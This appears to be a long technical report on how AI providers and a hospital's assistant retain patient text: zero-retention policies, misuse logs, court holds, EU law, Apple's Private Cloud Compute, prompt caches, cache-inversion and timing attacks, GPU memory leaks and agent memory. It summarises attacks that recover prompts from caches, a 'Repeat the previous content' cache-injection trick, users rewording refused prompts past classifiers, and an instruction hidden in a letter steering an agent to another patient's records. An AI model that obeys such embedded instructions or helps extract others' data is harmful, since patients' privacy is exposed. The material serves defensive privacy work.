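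It is harder to settle who can see the text while the software scans it. The central objection, made in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, is that software has to unlock data to scan it, wherever the data is stored. With a customer-managed key, the hospital can cut off access, but it can't tell what happens to the text while the software has access. A fault or a malicious update could copy text into an alert. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about OpenAI's work in this area, Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved challenges, along with trust boundaries, appeals and incidents. OpenAI is separately testing Private Inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while its model processes them.

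Anthropic published a white paper with its June rule. The paper covers the threats the company wants to detect and the privacy controls on the data, and Forrester says it also explains when data is kept longer than 30 days. But it was written for storage at Anthropic and doesn't establish how EFS reads records in a customer's account. Anthropic's help page linked to the paper in June and July, but the October version did not.

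OpenAI promised a white paper for September. Its August preview left much unexplained, including how the scanner gets access to text that OpenAI's staff can't decrypt. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had also said little about false positives. False positives matter to a hospital because OpenAI may restrict an account based on a category and a severity score, and the hospital might have to disclose patients' letters to win an appeal.

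As of September, neither company had published its specific criteria for judging activity unsafe or an independent audit of its design, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The endorsements in the announcements are weak evidence on these points. Anthropic's come from customers that helped design the system, a group Help Net Security describes as self-selected. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), a healthcare company's security chief praises OpenAI for collaborating with customers but doesn't report testing the system.

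The written rules can also change without much notice. In June, Anthropic's exception to the 30-day limit covered data "part of a safety investigation". By July, the exception on Anthropic's page covered anything its automated systems had flagged. Under the new wording, Anthropic can keep a letter past 30 days if a classifier flags it by mistake, and its general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years.

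Customers who use Claude through Amazon have also seen conflicting accounts of where retained data is kept. According to Anthropic's June page, it is kept inside the customer's Amazon environment. A post on Hacker Neus, a copy of a programmers' forum, quotes Amazon's launch announcement as warning that the data would leave Amazon's security boundary. A forum post is weak evidence, but a hospital on that platform should get the location written into its contract. Help Net Security reports that under EFS, the whole data flow on Amazon Bedrock stays within Amazon's environment.

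### Whether a customer-held log is zero retention

EFS satisfies ZDR, read as a promise about the provider, because Anthropic and its cloud partners hold no copy of the text once the transfer is complete. A thief who breaks into Anthropic's storage won't find the hospital's letters there, and Anthropic's staff can't browse them. The hospital already keeps the original letters in its patient records, so another encrypted copy under its own control adds less risk than a copy at a new company.

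On the other reading, the assistant as a whole has retained a request if any of its parts has. The claim is then false, because EFS requires a 30-day record that ordinary ZDR doesn't. This record can include the model's reasoning, which might contain a guess about a diagnosis that no doctor wrote down. A thief can steal the record from the hospital, and a court can order the hospital to produce it. Exame says that zero retention doesn't mean that no record exists, and Gogia similarly says of OpenAI's system that ZDR has moved the burden of investigation without removing it.

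The second reading is better for a hospital that has to account for the whole system, and "zero provider retention" would be a more accurate name. EFS still improves on Anthropic's June rule because fewer organisations hold the text, but it gives the hospital 60,000 more records to protect than using an older model under ordinary ZDR would.

Those records also sit in the kind of cloud storage that 302.ai left open to the public. Encryption makes the same mistake much less harmful, since a stranger who found the files couldn't read them without the key. The hospital therefore needs to store the key outside the account that holds the files. It should also ask what else the provider retains. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests asking about metadata, telemetry (automatic measurements of a system's use) and safety signals as well as prompts.

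### When a court stops deletion

A court order can prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete data. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement over the use of its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed from its systems within 30 days. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

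On 9 October 2025 the court ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs, effective 26 September. OpenAI could then return to its normal deletion practice, but it still had to keep the logs it had saved during the roughly four and a half months under the order. In January 2026 Judge Stein upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

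In the summer of 2025, a court order prevented OpenAI from keeping its promise to delete data when users pressed "delete". According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because it had never had their data. A promise not to store data is therefore stronger than a promise to delete it after 30 days, because a court order that arrives on day 29 can extend retention indefinitely.

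American courts can require a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". A provider without the keys to logs held by its customers has a good argument that it doesn't control them, though an opponent could reply that the provider's software reads them regularly. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed the question by September. Even if the provider wins that argument, the opponent can ask the court to order the hospital to produce the logs, and the hospital would then have to pay its own lawyers to respond.

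### Legal limits and legal minimums in Europe

Article 5 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. The hospital therefore needs a stated purpose for each log, and the possibility that a log might be useful is not enough. The provider's 30-day requirement explains why the log exists, but the hospital still has to justify choosing a model that needs one.

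Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example when the organisation no longer needs it. There are exceptions, including for legal duties and legal claims. The hospital must answer a request without undue delay and normally within a month. This could be difficult under EFS if hospital staff can't read the protected records, because they would have to find one patient's letters among 60,000 without opening any. Records that expire after 30 days will often be gone by the deadline, but the hospital can't plan to wait for that because it must act without undue delay.

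The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires records to be kept for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep any logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override both periods.

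The hospital may fall outside these duties. The Act lists the triage of emergency patients as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. An assistant that only summarises letters and sets reminders may fit neither category, but it could become high-risk if it later starts to rank patients by urgency. A hospital that builds the assistant on somebody else's model and puts it into service under its own name can be both provider and deployer.

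The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which leaves more time to prepare. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A 30-day log for misuse detection is too short to meet a six-month duty, but the hospital needn't extend it. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 specifies what the logs must make possible and doesn't require the full text of every request. A separate event log that records times, users, software versions and actions, but not the letters themselves, may satisfy the AI Act while still allowing the text to expire under the GDPR.

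### What each kind of record would let a reviewer find

The hospital's main options for recording past use are to keep every request in full, keep only the requests that a classifier flags, or keep metadata without text. Over 30 days, the full text takes 2.4 GB. If the classifier flags one request in 1,000, the 60 flagged requests take 2.4 MB. Metadata at 200 bytes a request takes 12 MB. All three are small enough to store easily, so the choice depends on what a reviewer could learn from each.

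| What happened | Full records | Flagged requests only | Metadata only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody rewords a refused prompt 300 times | Every attempt, and what the successful one produced | The refused attempts, but perhaps not the successful one | A burst of requests and refusals |
| A thief uses the hospital's access key | The unusual traffic and its purpose | Often nothing | An unfamiliar address, hour or volume |
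| An intruder splits an attack into harmless-looking steps | The whole sequence | Little or nothing | An odd sequence of tool calls, if the log names the tools |
| The assistant sets the wrong reminder | The letter and the answer behind it | Nothing | When it set the reminder, and at whose request |

Keeping only flagged requests works worst for the misuse that led providers to ask for records. The classifier that checks requests one at a time also decides which ones to save, so the record omits whatever the classifier misses. If one of the 300 variations succeeds because the classifier doesn't recognise it, that variation won't be in the record. Flagged records are useful mainly for checking whether an alert was justified.

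Metadata gives the first sign of a stolen key as reliably as the full text would, and it can show a burst of refusals without storing any prompt text. But a reviewer couldn't tell from metadata alone whether the burst came from an attacker or from a faulty program that kept resending the same letter. Metadata can also expose patients, as with the token counts that reveal the HIV clinic or the classifier results that Anthropic keeps even under ZDR.

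Only the full text would let a reviewer reconstruct a split attack or see why the assistant misread a letter. But a doctor may not discover a wrong reminder until the patient misses an appointment three months later, after a 30-day log has been deleted. It would be cheaper for the hospital to store the final summary and a reference to the original letter in the patient's record, which it has to keep anyway, than to keep the full log for longer.

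### A retention schedule for the hospital

These considerations favour keeping text briefly and metadata for longer. The schedule below assumes that the hospital uses a model with a 30-day requirement and wants to be ready for the AI Act. The provider sets the 30 days, and the Act sets the six months for the event log. The hospital should decide the other limits with its own lawyers.

| Record | Purpose | Keep for | Who may read it |
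|---|---|---|---|
| Full requests and answers, encrypted in the hospital's cloud account | Finding misuse across requests | 30 days | Scanning software |
| Text of a flagged request | Investigating an alert | Until the case closes, six months at most | Two named reviewers |
| Event log without text | Audit, stolen keys, AI Act duties | Six months | Security staff and auditors |
| Log of who read any record | Checking the reviewers | One year | Data protection officer |
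| Reminder codes | Follow-up care | Until the reminder date, 512 days at most | Ward staff |
| Anything under a legal hold | Evidence in a dispute | Until the hold ends | Hospital's lawyers |

The log of who read what has to be kept longer than the text. If the system deleted each entry along with the letter it refers to, a reviewer could look up a neighbour's letter on day 29 and the evidence would be gone by day 31. The reviewers shouldn't be able to edit the log either, a rule the hospital can copy from Anthropic and enforce with storage that blocks changes until a set date. Such storage also blocks early deletion, so the log should identify each record by a random number and leave out the patient's name.

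Legal holds need their own storage. If a court orders the hospital to keep one patient's records, the hospital can copy them there and let the rest expire on schedule, if the order allows it. Without that storage, the quickest way to comply is to turn off deletion for all 60,000 records, and it stays off until someone remembers to turn it back on.

The hospital also needs staff to review the alerts. If one request in 1,000 is flagged, there would be two to review each day, which a security officer could do in a morning. If one in 100 is flagged, there would be 20, most of them probably false alarms, since nurses rarely attempt cyberattacks. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms tend to stop reading carefully, and the hospital would then be storing patients' letters without the careful review that justified keeping them. It should record how many alerts turn out to be real and use that figure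 when it next reviews the schedule.

The hospital can check most of this schedule. Each week, an administrator can list the files in the hospital's account and look for any older than 30 days, even if they can't read them. An automatic expiry rule is more reliable for that account because nobody has to remember to delete old files, but it doesn't delete copies in backups or in the second, readable log that reviewers may need. The hospital still has to take the provider's word that the temporary copies are deleted after the transfer and that alerts contain no text.

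## Building a model server that forgets each request

A provider can promise in good faith to delete its temporary copies of the hospital's letters and still keep some by accident. For example, an engineer might back up a running server while the letters are still in it. Rules against this are weakest during an outage, when the people with the most access are in the greatest hurry. A provider can rely less on rules if it builds the server with no general log to turn on and no way for engineers to log in.

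Apple took this approach with Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's announcement of the system, requires stateless computation, meaning that the server may use personal data only to answer the request and may not keep any of it afterwards in logs or for debugging. Some of Apple's design choices remove a capability from the server, while others leave a capability in place and depend on software or staff not to misuse it.

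### Storage, logs and access in Private Cloud Compute

PCC keeps the text away from machines that don't need it. The user's device encrypts each request so that only the servers that run the model, which Apple calls nodes, can decrypt it. The load balancers in front of them can read only limited routing data. Apple designed it this way because a load balancer that could decrypt traffic might log thousands of requests while someone troubleshoots it.

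A node has to read its programs and the model's weights from somewhere, but it doesn't need to save requests. The strictest design has no writable permanent disk and keeps temporary files in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Apple's nodes have a writable data volume, but they encrypt it. At every restart, a security processor called the Secure Enclave creates a new random key for the volume and never saves the key, so nobody can read what the node wrote before the restart. This method, called crypto-erasure, makes data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key.

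The erasure happens only when a node restarts, and Apple's announcement doesn't say how often that is. If a fault caused a node to write prompts to the volume, and it ran for 30 days without restarting, it could accumulate 30 days of prompts.

On most servers, a programmer can send any text to the log, so one careless line that prints the prompt whenever an error occurs would save letters there. PCC has no general-purpose logging mechanism, and only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave a node. Apple's reviewers still decide which fields to allow, and if they allowed one for free-text error messages, it could carry a whole letter.

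Fixed numeric fields hold much less information than text. Suppose the hospital's supplier logs each request's duration as a 16-bit number, its token count as a 14-bit number and an 8-bit error code. Each entry holds at most 38 bits, so the hospital's 2,000 requests a day would produce under 10 KB of log data, compared with 80 MB of text. The bound on retained bits from the first section applies to both the log and the reminder store.

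In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced that it had published source code for several parts of the system, including the program that filters logs as they leave a node. Outside researchers can read the filter's code and run the node's software on a Mac. Apple offers up to $50,000 for finding an accidental disclosure caused by a deployment or configuration problem.

PCC nodes also have no remote shell (a program for typing commands into a distant machine) and no interactive debugger. An administrator can't install either later, because the node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it. The same mechanism prevents software from compiling new code while the node is running. Apple could still sign a new release that contained a shell, which is one reason its devices check a node's software by remote attestation before they send anything.

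Apple's announcement doesn't discuss crash dumps. On an ordinary Linux server, an operator can turn dumps off, exclude the regions of memory that hold prompts, or keep only the names of the functions that were running. Excluding regions works only if the programmers know every place the text might be, including temporary copies made by libraries they didn't write. Turning dumps off is safer, but an engineer can turn them on again unless the server runs only signed software with fixed settings.

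### Replacing workers and clearing memory

PCC's inference process, the program that runs the model, deletes each request's data when the request finishes, but this depends on the program being correct. A common bug is a list that the programmer forgot to empty, so old requests pile up unnoticed in memory. Apple limits the damage by periodically recycling the address spaces that handle user data. When a process ends, the operating system takes back all its memory, including anything the program failed to delete, and clears it before another process can use it.

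Replacing a worker regularly limits how many earlier requests a fault can expose. If the provider replaces it after every 100 requests, a fault can expose at most the 99 that came before the current one. Replacing it after every request would leave none to expose, but a worker that holds the model is slow to restart. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits each, and loading it at 10 GB a second takes 14 seconds. Engineers therefore read incoming text in a small process that they can replace quickly, and hold the weights in a separate process that lasts longer. PCC runs the initial processing of requests in its own address space. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* reports that the version on Google Cloud keeps the stateless requirement and also makes shared inference software short-lived.

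| Design choice | What PCC does | Capability removed or use forbidden | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent storage | Picks a new disk key at every restart | Removed, once the node restarts | Anything written since the last restart |
| Logs | Lets out only fields approved in advance | General logging removed; reviewers must keep text out of the approved fields | Contents of the approved fields |
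| Remote access | Includes no shell or debugger | Removed, unless Apple signs different software | Nothing by this route |
| Crash dumps | Not covered in the announcement | Removed only if staff can't change the setting | Memory at the time of the crash |
| Worker processes | Recycles address spaces periodically | Removed at each replacement | Leftovers since the last replacement |
| Request data in memory | Deletes it when the request ends | Forbidden; depends on correct code | Whatever the code misses |

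The disk key and the lack of a shell are the strongest parts of the design, since they protect every request as long as the hardware and the signed software work as described. Deleting request data from memory is a weaker protection. Researchers can look for mistakes in the code, but Apple doesn't claim to have proved there are none.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, accepts that Apple's no-retention claim may be true if PCC only runs models, but says Apple would retain data if it also used PCC for training. *OpenPcc* (2026) compares six designs for private AI servers. It grades Apple's and Google's as fully meeting its non-retention standard and Anthropic's published design as partly meeting it. The grades are based on public documents, so they measure what the companies claim and explain more than what their servers do.

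Apple has also expanded PCC since 2024. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published terms, captured a newer table of contents for Apple's security guide. It lists a "Multi-Turn Agent" that works over a persistent connection "with bounded cross-request state", so at least one PCC application keeps some information from one request to the next, as the hospital's assistant does with its reminders.

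### How a prompt cache works

*OpenPcc* requires a server to wipe the KV cache, along with the decrypted prompt, before the response leaves the machine. Many commercial servers deliberately keep it, because reusing it saves a great deal of computing. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The server splits the request into tokens and groups them into blocks, often of 16 tokens.
2. For each token, each layer of the model computes a key vector and a value vector. These depend on that token and the ones before it, but never on later ones.
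3. The server stores the vectors, with a label computed from the block's tokens and everything that precedes them.
4. When another request arrives, the server computes labels for its blocks and looks for matches, starting from the beginning.
5. It reuses the stored vectors up to the first block that differs and computes the rest.
6. After a set time, or when space runs out, it discards the vectors.

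A match has to start at the first token. If the hospital's requests began with the patient's name, the model would have to reprocess everything after the name for each patient. Developers therefore put the assistant's fixed instructions first and the letter last. If the nurse asks a second question about the same letter and the software resends the earlier conversation, the server can reuse the letter's vectors as well.

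### Why caches end up on disk

Consider a model with 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of dimension 128, which stores each value in 16 bits. These are the dimensions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Each token needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last is the number of bytes in 16 bits. A hospital request of 10,000 tokens therefore produces a cache of about 3.3 GB from 40 KB of text. That is more than 80,000 times the size of the text, and as much as the hospital's text for 41 days.

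A server with eight GPUs of 80 GB each has 640 GB of GPU memory. The model's weights take up 140 GB, which leaves room for the caches of about 150 such requests. Keeping every cache for a day would take 6.6 TB for this one hospital. Storing the shared instructions only once would reduce the total, and storing each value in eight bits would halve it, but the provider would also need memory for its other customers' caches.

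Ordinary server memory is larger than GPU memory, but it also fills up. Solid-state disks are much cheaper, and a few of them can hold the hospital's caches for a whole day. Reading 3.3 GB back from a fast disk takes about half a second, during which the GPUs can work on other requests. Clark (2025), in *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?*, reports that most commercial systems move caches to disk, including many whose operators don't advertise prompt caching or offer a discount for it. A provider can therefore have written a form of the hospital's letter to disk without anyone choosing a storage feature.

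### Whether a stored cache counts as keeping the prompt

Clark wrote for OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Google had said that automatic prompt caching is retention. OpenRouter disagreed and decided to count a service as having ZDR if it stored nothing except such a cache.

Clark mainly argues that the disk holds arrays of numbers that nobody can practically turn back into text. OpenRouter asked the large cloud companies that host proprietary models, and they confirmed that they don't write text or tokens to the disks with the arrays. Clark adds that the data is short-lived, that operators typically encrypt the disks, and that the same numbers also pass through ordinary memory, which no one calls retention. He doubts that customers who ask for ZDR want to give up caching. OpenRouter benefits from this reading because more of the services it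 sells then qualify as ZDR, but it publishes a list of those that cache so that customers can avoid them.

A stored cache counts as retention under the first section's definition even if nobody can decode it, because its readable contents would differ if the patient had said something else. But the practical risk depends on how hard the cache is to decode, and research on that question has gone against Clark's main argument.

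*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token, and the model computes keys and values from them. The proof covers transformers that read text from left to right and whose components are all real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness. It assumes random starting weights and a finite number of training steps by gradient descent, the usual training method, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

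For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the weights, a type of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. At least one setting of the weights gives the two prompts different final states, so the distance isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final state. A step of gradient descent can't map a region with volume onto a set without volume, so training doesn't create collisions either.

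The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, the final state has 8,192 values, which at 16 bits each can take at most 2^131,072 combinations. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or roughly 17 bits per token, so there are about 2^170,000 possible requests of 10,000 tokens, and some must share a final state. This doesn't protect the hospital, since nearly all of those requests are gibberish and real letters contain far less information per token. The full KV cache for such a request also has about 26 billion bits, far more than enough to distinguish all the possible requests.

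Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly by comparing the final states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none. They then took the 10 prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Storing the weights at lower precision didn't cause any collisions either.

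To exploit unique states, an attacker also needs a way to recover the prompt from them, and the same paper gives one, called SipIt. It tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed hidden state, keeps that token, and does the same for the next. In tests on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. On a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens, at about nine minutes each. At that rate, a 10,000-token letter would take at least six days on one GPU.

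SipIt needs the model's weights and the hidden state of every token at one layer. A KV cache contains only the keys and values computed from hidden states. In Llama-3.1-70B, each layer reduces a token's hidden state of 8,192 numbers to a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that any system that stores them should treat them as the user's text. Their experiments support this for hidden states, but not directly for caches.

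In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested three attacks on caches, using 1,000 real chatbot conversations and seven models with one to eight billion parameters. They assumed that the attacker is the service provider, or has the same access, and can read the unencrypted cache and the model's weights.

- The inversion attack reverses the multiplication that produced the keys and values. It recovered almost everything from the first layer of two models, but produced noise from deeper layers and failed on most recent designs, which compress keys and values.
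- The collision attack guesses each token, computes the key it would produce, and compares it with the stored one. It tries likely words first and stops when one candidate is a clear outlier. A single layer of the cache is enough.
- The injection attack loads the stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". It recovers the gist more often than the exact words.

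The collision attack worked best. When the attacker had first studied the caches of known prompts, the reconstructions scored between 0.98 and 1.00 for similarity in meaning on five models, where 1 means identical. The developers of a sixth model had made it by further training a public model, and the researchers attacked it using the public model's weights. Those reconstructions scored 0.89 on the first layer but only 0.26 on the middle one.

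The attack failed completely when Luo and colleagues used the weights of LLaMA-7B on a cache from LLaMA-2-7B. The two models have almost the same design, but Meta trained them separately, so the attacker evidently needs the right weights or closely related ones, although Luo and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch in architecture. Someone who steals a disk from a company with a secret model may therefore be unable to read the caches on it. The company's own staff could still read them, as could an intruder who had also taken the weights, and anyone can download the weights of an open model. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes a related attack on hidden states that also transfers from a known model to versions that others have trained further.

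The labels on the cached blocks also leak information. Clark describes the label as a one-way hash, a short code that nobody can reverse, but someone who knows how the server computes it can hash a guess and compare the codes. Hospital letters often follow a template, so a person who knows everything in a letter except the drug name could hash it with each drug on a list until the codes match. The server can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash.

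### Hiding or encrypting the cache

Luo and colleagues proposed a defence called KV-Cloak, which mixes the cached values with secret matrices and randomly shuffles the tokens within each block. They report that it usually adds less than 1% to the delay. They considered ordinary encryption too slow for caches of this size.

*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) broke KV-Cloak within about 15 months. Its attack exploits a symmetry between the rows of a block to work out how to undo the mixing. In tests on 3,000 real prompts and eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters, it recovered every token, although not their order. The researchers then used a search to reorder the tokens, which produced text very close in meaning to the original. For sensitive values in a prompt, the attack's first guess was right 97.5% of the time. The paper proposes a replacement, VeilKV, but the speed with which KV-Cloak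 was broken is a reason to prefer standard encryption where practical.

Encrypting cached data on disk is practical for at least one large provider, since OpenAI already encrypts the caches it writes to storage. The overhead that worries Luo and colleagues applies mainly to traffic between machines while the model is answering. If a provider encrypts cached data on disk and loses the key at every restart, as PCC does with its data volume, a stolen disk is useless, and Clark is largely right that the disk is no worse than memory. If the provider keeps the key in a central service, anyone with access to that service could decrypt the caches until they expire. A hospital should therefore ask who holds the key and when it disappears, as well as whether the cache goes to disk.

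### Detecting other people's prompts by timing

A cache can reveal information to someone who has no access to the server, because a request that matches cached content gets a faster answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) based a statistical test on this timing difference in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*.

One account, the victim, sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters between one and 25 times. Another account, the attacker, sends a prompt with the same first 95% and measures the time until the first token of the answer. The attacker also times new random prompts for comparison. The researchers collected 250 response times for each kind of prompt and used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to check whether matching prompts tended to get faster answers. They counted a difference only if it would occur by chance less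 than once in 100 million tests. Each test cost a few dollars.

They tried to reject the hypothesis that the provider stores nothing about the victim's prompt that affects the response time of any later prompt from the attacker. This hypothesis is close to the definition of retention.

"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and found caching at eight. The tests began with one user's own repeated prompts, then covered two users in one organisation, and finally users with no connection to each other. Unconnected users shared a cache for at least one model at seven of the eight providers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The OpenAI model affected was one that turns text into vectors for searching. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as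 both companies had documented.

The researchers told the providers what they had found in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its model before the paper came out.

An attacker could use the timing to confirm a guess, but Gu and colleagues couldn't use it to read an unknown prompt word by word because they couldn't reliably detect one additional matching token. Each guess also puts the attacker's own prompt in the cache, which spoils a second measurement. Luo and colleagues add that a server working in blocks of 16 tokens gives no signal until the attacker has guessed a whole block, which has about 10^80 possibilities for arbitrary text. There may be only a few hundred possibilities for a letter with a fixed template and one unknown drug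 name. The attacker would still need to know all the text before that point, so a colleague at the hospital is a more plausible attacker than a stranger.

A hospital could use this test to detect a shared cache at its own supplier, but a negative result wouldn't establish that the supplier has none. DeepSeek had announced a prompt cache and reported the number of cached tokens with each answer, yet Gu and colleagues saw no difference in its response times. They used the token counts to confirm that DeepSeek kept users' caches separate.

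### Separate caches, expiry times and their cost

Giving each customer a separate cache removes the leak between customers. Fahey (2026) says in *CacheProbe* that most providers now separate caches by account or organisation, and asks whether a gateway can undo this protection. The gateway OpenRouter may send many customers' requests under its own account, so a provider that separates caches by account would treat all those customers as one. The hospital's gateway creates the same problem on a smaller scale if it sends every nurse's requests under a single account.

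Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user, and expect this to keep much of the speed because different users rarely send prompts that start with the same long text. That expectation is reasonable for people who write their own prompts, but the hospital's nurses all use an assistant with the same instructions. Suppose those instructions take up 3,000 of the 10,000 tokens in each request, 200 nurses each send 10 requests an hour apart, and the provider discards a cache after five minutes without use.

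| Arrangement | Prompt processing saved | Storage for the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One cache for the hospital, five-minute expiry | About 30% | 1 GB |
| One cache per nurse, five-minute expiry | None | 1 GB for each nurse active in the last five minutes |
| One cache per nurse, 24-hour expiry | About 27% | About 200 GB |

A shared cache receives a request every 18 seconds on average, so the instructions are nearly always available. With separate caches and a short expiry time, the instructions have always expired by the time the same nurse returns. Strict separation can therefore lead to longer retention, because the provider can recover most of the saving by lengthening the expiry time. Doing so stores 200 copies of identical instructions and gives the provider a stronger reason to use disks.

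The hospital can avoid most of this trade-off by caching only the instructions, which contain nothing about patients. Some providers offer explicit caching, where the customer marks which part of the prompt to store. The server then processes each letter from scratch, which takes extra computation only when a nurse asks another question about the same letter. Explicit caching protects the letters only if the provider doesn't also cache the rest of the prompt automatically. A letter cached at the customer's request is just as readable as any other cached letter, although Clark says that explicit caching never counts as retention because the customer asked for it.

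Gu and colleagues also suggest that a provider could delay its answers when it finds a match in the cache, so that they take as long as any other answer. The provider would still save computing, but customers would no longer get faster answers. The delay hides the cache from outsiders but doesn't remove anything from it.

### Data left in GPU memory

In January 2024 Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program on a GPU read data another had left in local memory. Each part of a GPU uses this small, fast memory as scratch space. They wrote a program that requested local memory and copied out its contents without first writing anything there.

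The program recovered about 5.5 MB from one AMD graphics card each time the GPU ran a piece of work. This added up to about 181 MB over a whole answer from a seven-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the answer with high accuracy. The attacker needed to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which is possible on a shared machine but not through a chatbot's API. The flaw affected some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA, whose chips run most large commercial models, said its devices weren't affected.

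Apple fixed the problem in its newest processors at the time, the M3 and A17, but some older devices were still vulnerable when the researchers published. Qualcomm and Imagination issued software fixes. AMD developed a mode that clears local memory between programs and stops them from running side by side, but an administrator has to enable it. An operator with AMD hardware from that period should check that this mode is on rather than assume that a driver update solved the problem.

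Newer data-centre GPUs have stronger barriers between customers. *OpenPcc* runs on NVIDIA's H100 in its confidential-computing mode, in which the processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange. NVIDIA also designed the GPU to clear its memory when an operator resets it between one customer's virtual machine and another's. Clearing memory doesn't stop a program on the same machine from observing a model while it runs. *LLMs in Cloud* describes an attack on models running on a local machine that needs no special privileges and infers tokens from patterns of access to the hardware cache.

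These barriers also don't separate two requests to the same model server. The server typically reserves most of the GPU's memory when it starts and divides it among requests itself. When a request ends, the server marks the request's memory blocks as free, but the old keys and values stay there until another request needs the space. Later requests shouldn't be able to read them, because the server tracks which blocks belong to which request. A fault in that tracking could mix one patient's letter into another's answer, and the hardware wouldn't detect it, since both requests' memory belongs to the same program.

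The server can prevent this by overwriting the blocks with zeros as soon as the answer is complete. An H100 can write roughly 3 TB a second to its own memory, so clearing the 3.3 GB from one hospital request takes about a millisecond. When a nurse asks a second question about the same letter, the server has to process all 10,000 tokens again, which takes longer than clearing the memory did.

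## Limiting what an agent carries from one task to the next

If a hospital's AI assistant copies a discharge letter into a notes file, the letter can still be on the provider's disks a year later, even if the provider cleared the request from GPU memory within a millisecond. Nothing in the model server prevents this. The hospital needs the assistant to save some things, such as reminders, so it has to decide what the assistant may save and enforce that decision on a program whose next output nobody can predict.

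### How an agent remembers

Answering a request doesn't change a model's weights, so the model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. An agent appears to remember because the program around the model saves something and later feeds it back to the model. The program may save the model's internal vectors, text in a file, fields in a database or passages in a vector store.

If an agent resets after every task, its designer can check safety one task at a time. Ding and colleagues point out that this is not enough once saved state can influence later actions. A stored preference can fill in the details of a tool call without anyone noticing, and a saved password can keep granting access after its owner meant it to expire. Ding and colleagues suggest asking six questions about each saved item: what permits it to influence an action, who may use it, whether it can change, where it came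 from, whether somebody can undo its effects, and whether it serves as evidence, a preference or a command.

### Controls on writing, storing, retrieving and updating

Agents often save more than their users ask them to. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation summaries, observations and memories shared by other agents among the things that enter memory. The survey also describes an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which an agent's notes on a session sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. In a hospital, "she thinks she may be allergic to penicillin" could become "allergic to penicillin".

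The strongest control on writing is to let the model write only through narrow functions. The hospital's assistant can call one function, which sets a reminder, and the program behind it rejects any field that isn't on its list of allowed fields.

Stored memories need expiry dates and separation between patients. Mudgal and colleagues traced leaks between users to a shared pool of memories that returned one person's entries to another. In their tests with invented users, separate stores, a filter on each entry's owner, or an ownership check on the search results could each block the leak. When the assistant retrieves a reminder, the program should take the patient's identity from the open appointment, not from the model. Otherwise, an instruction hidden in a letter could make the model request another patient's records.

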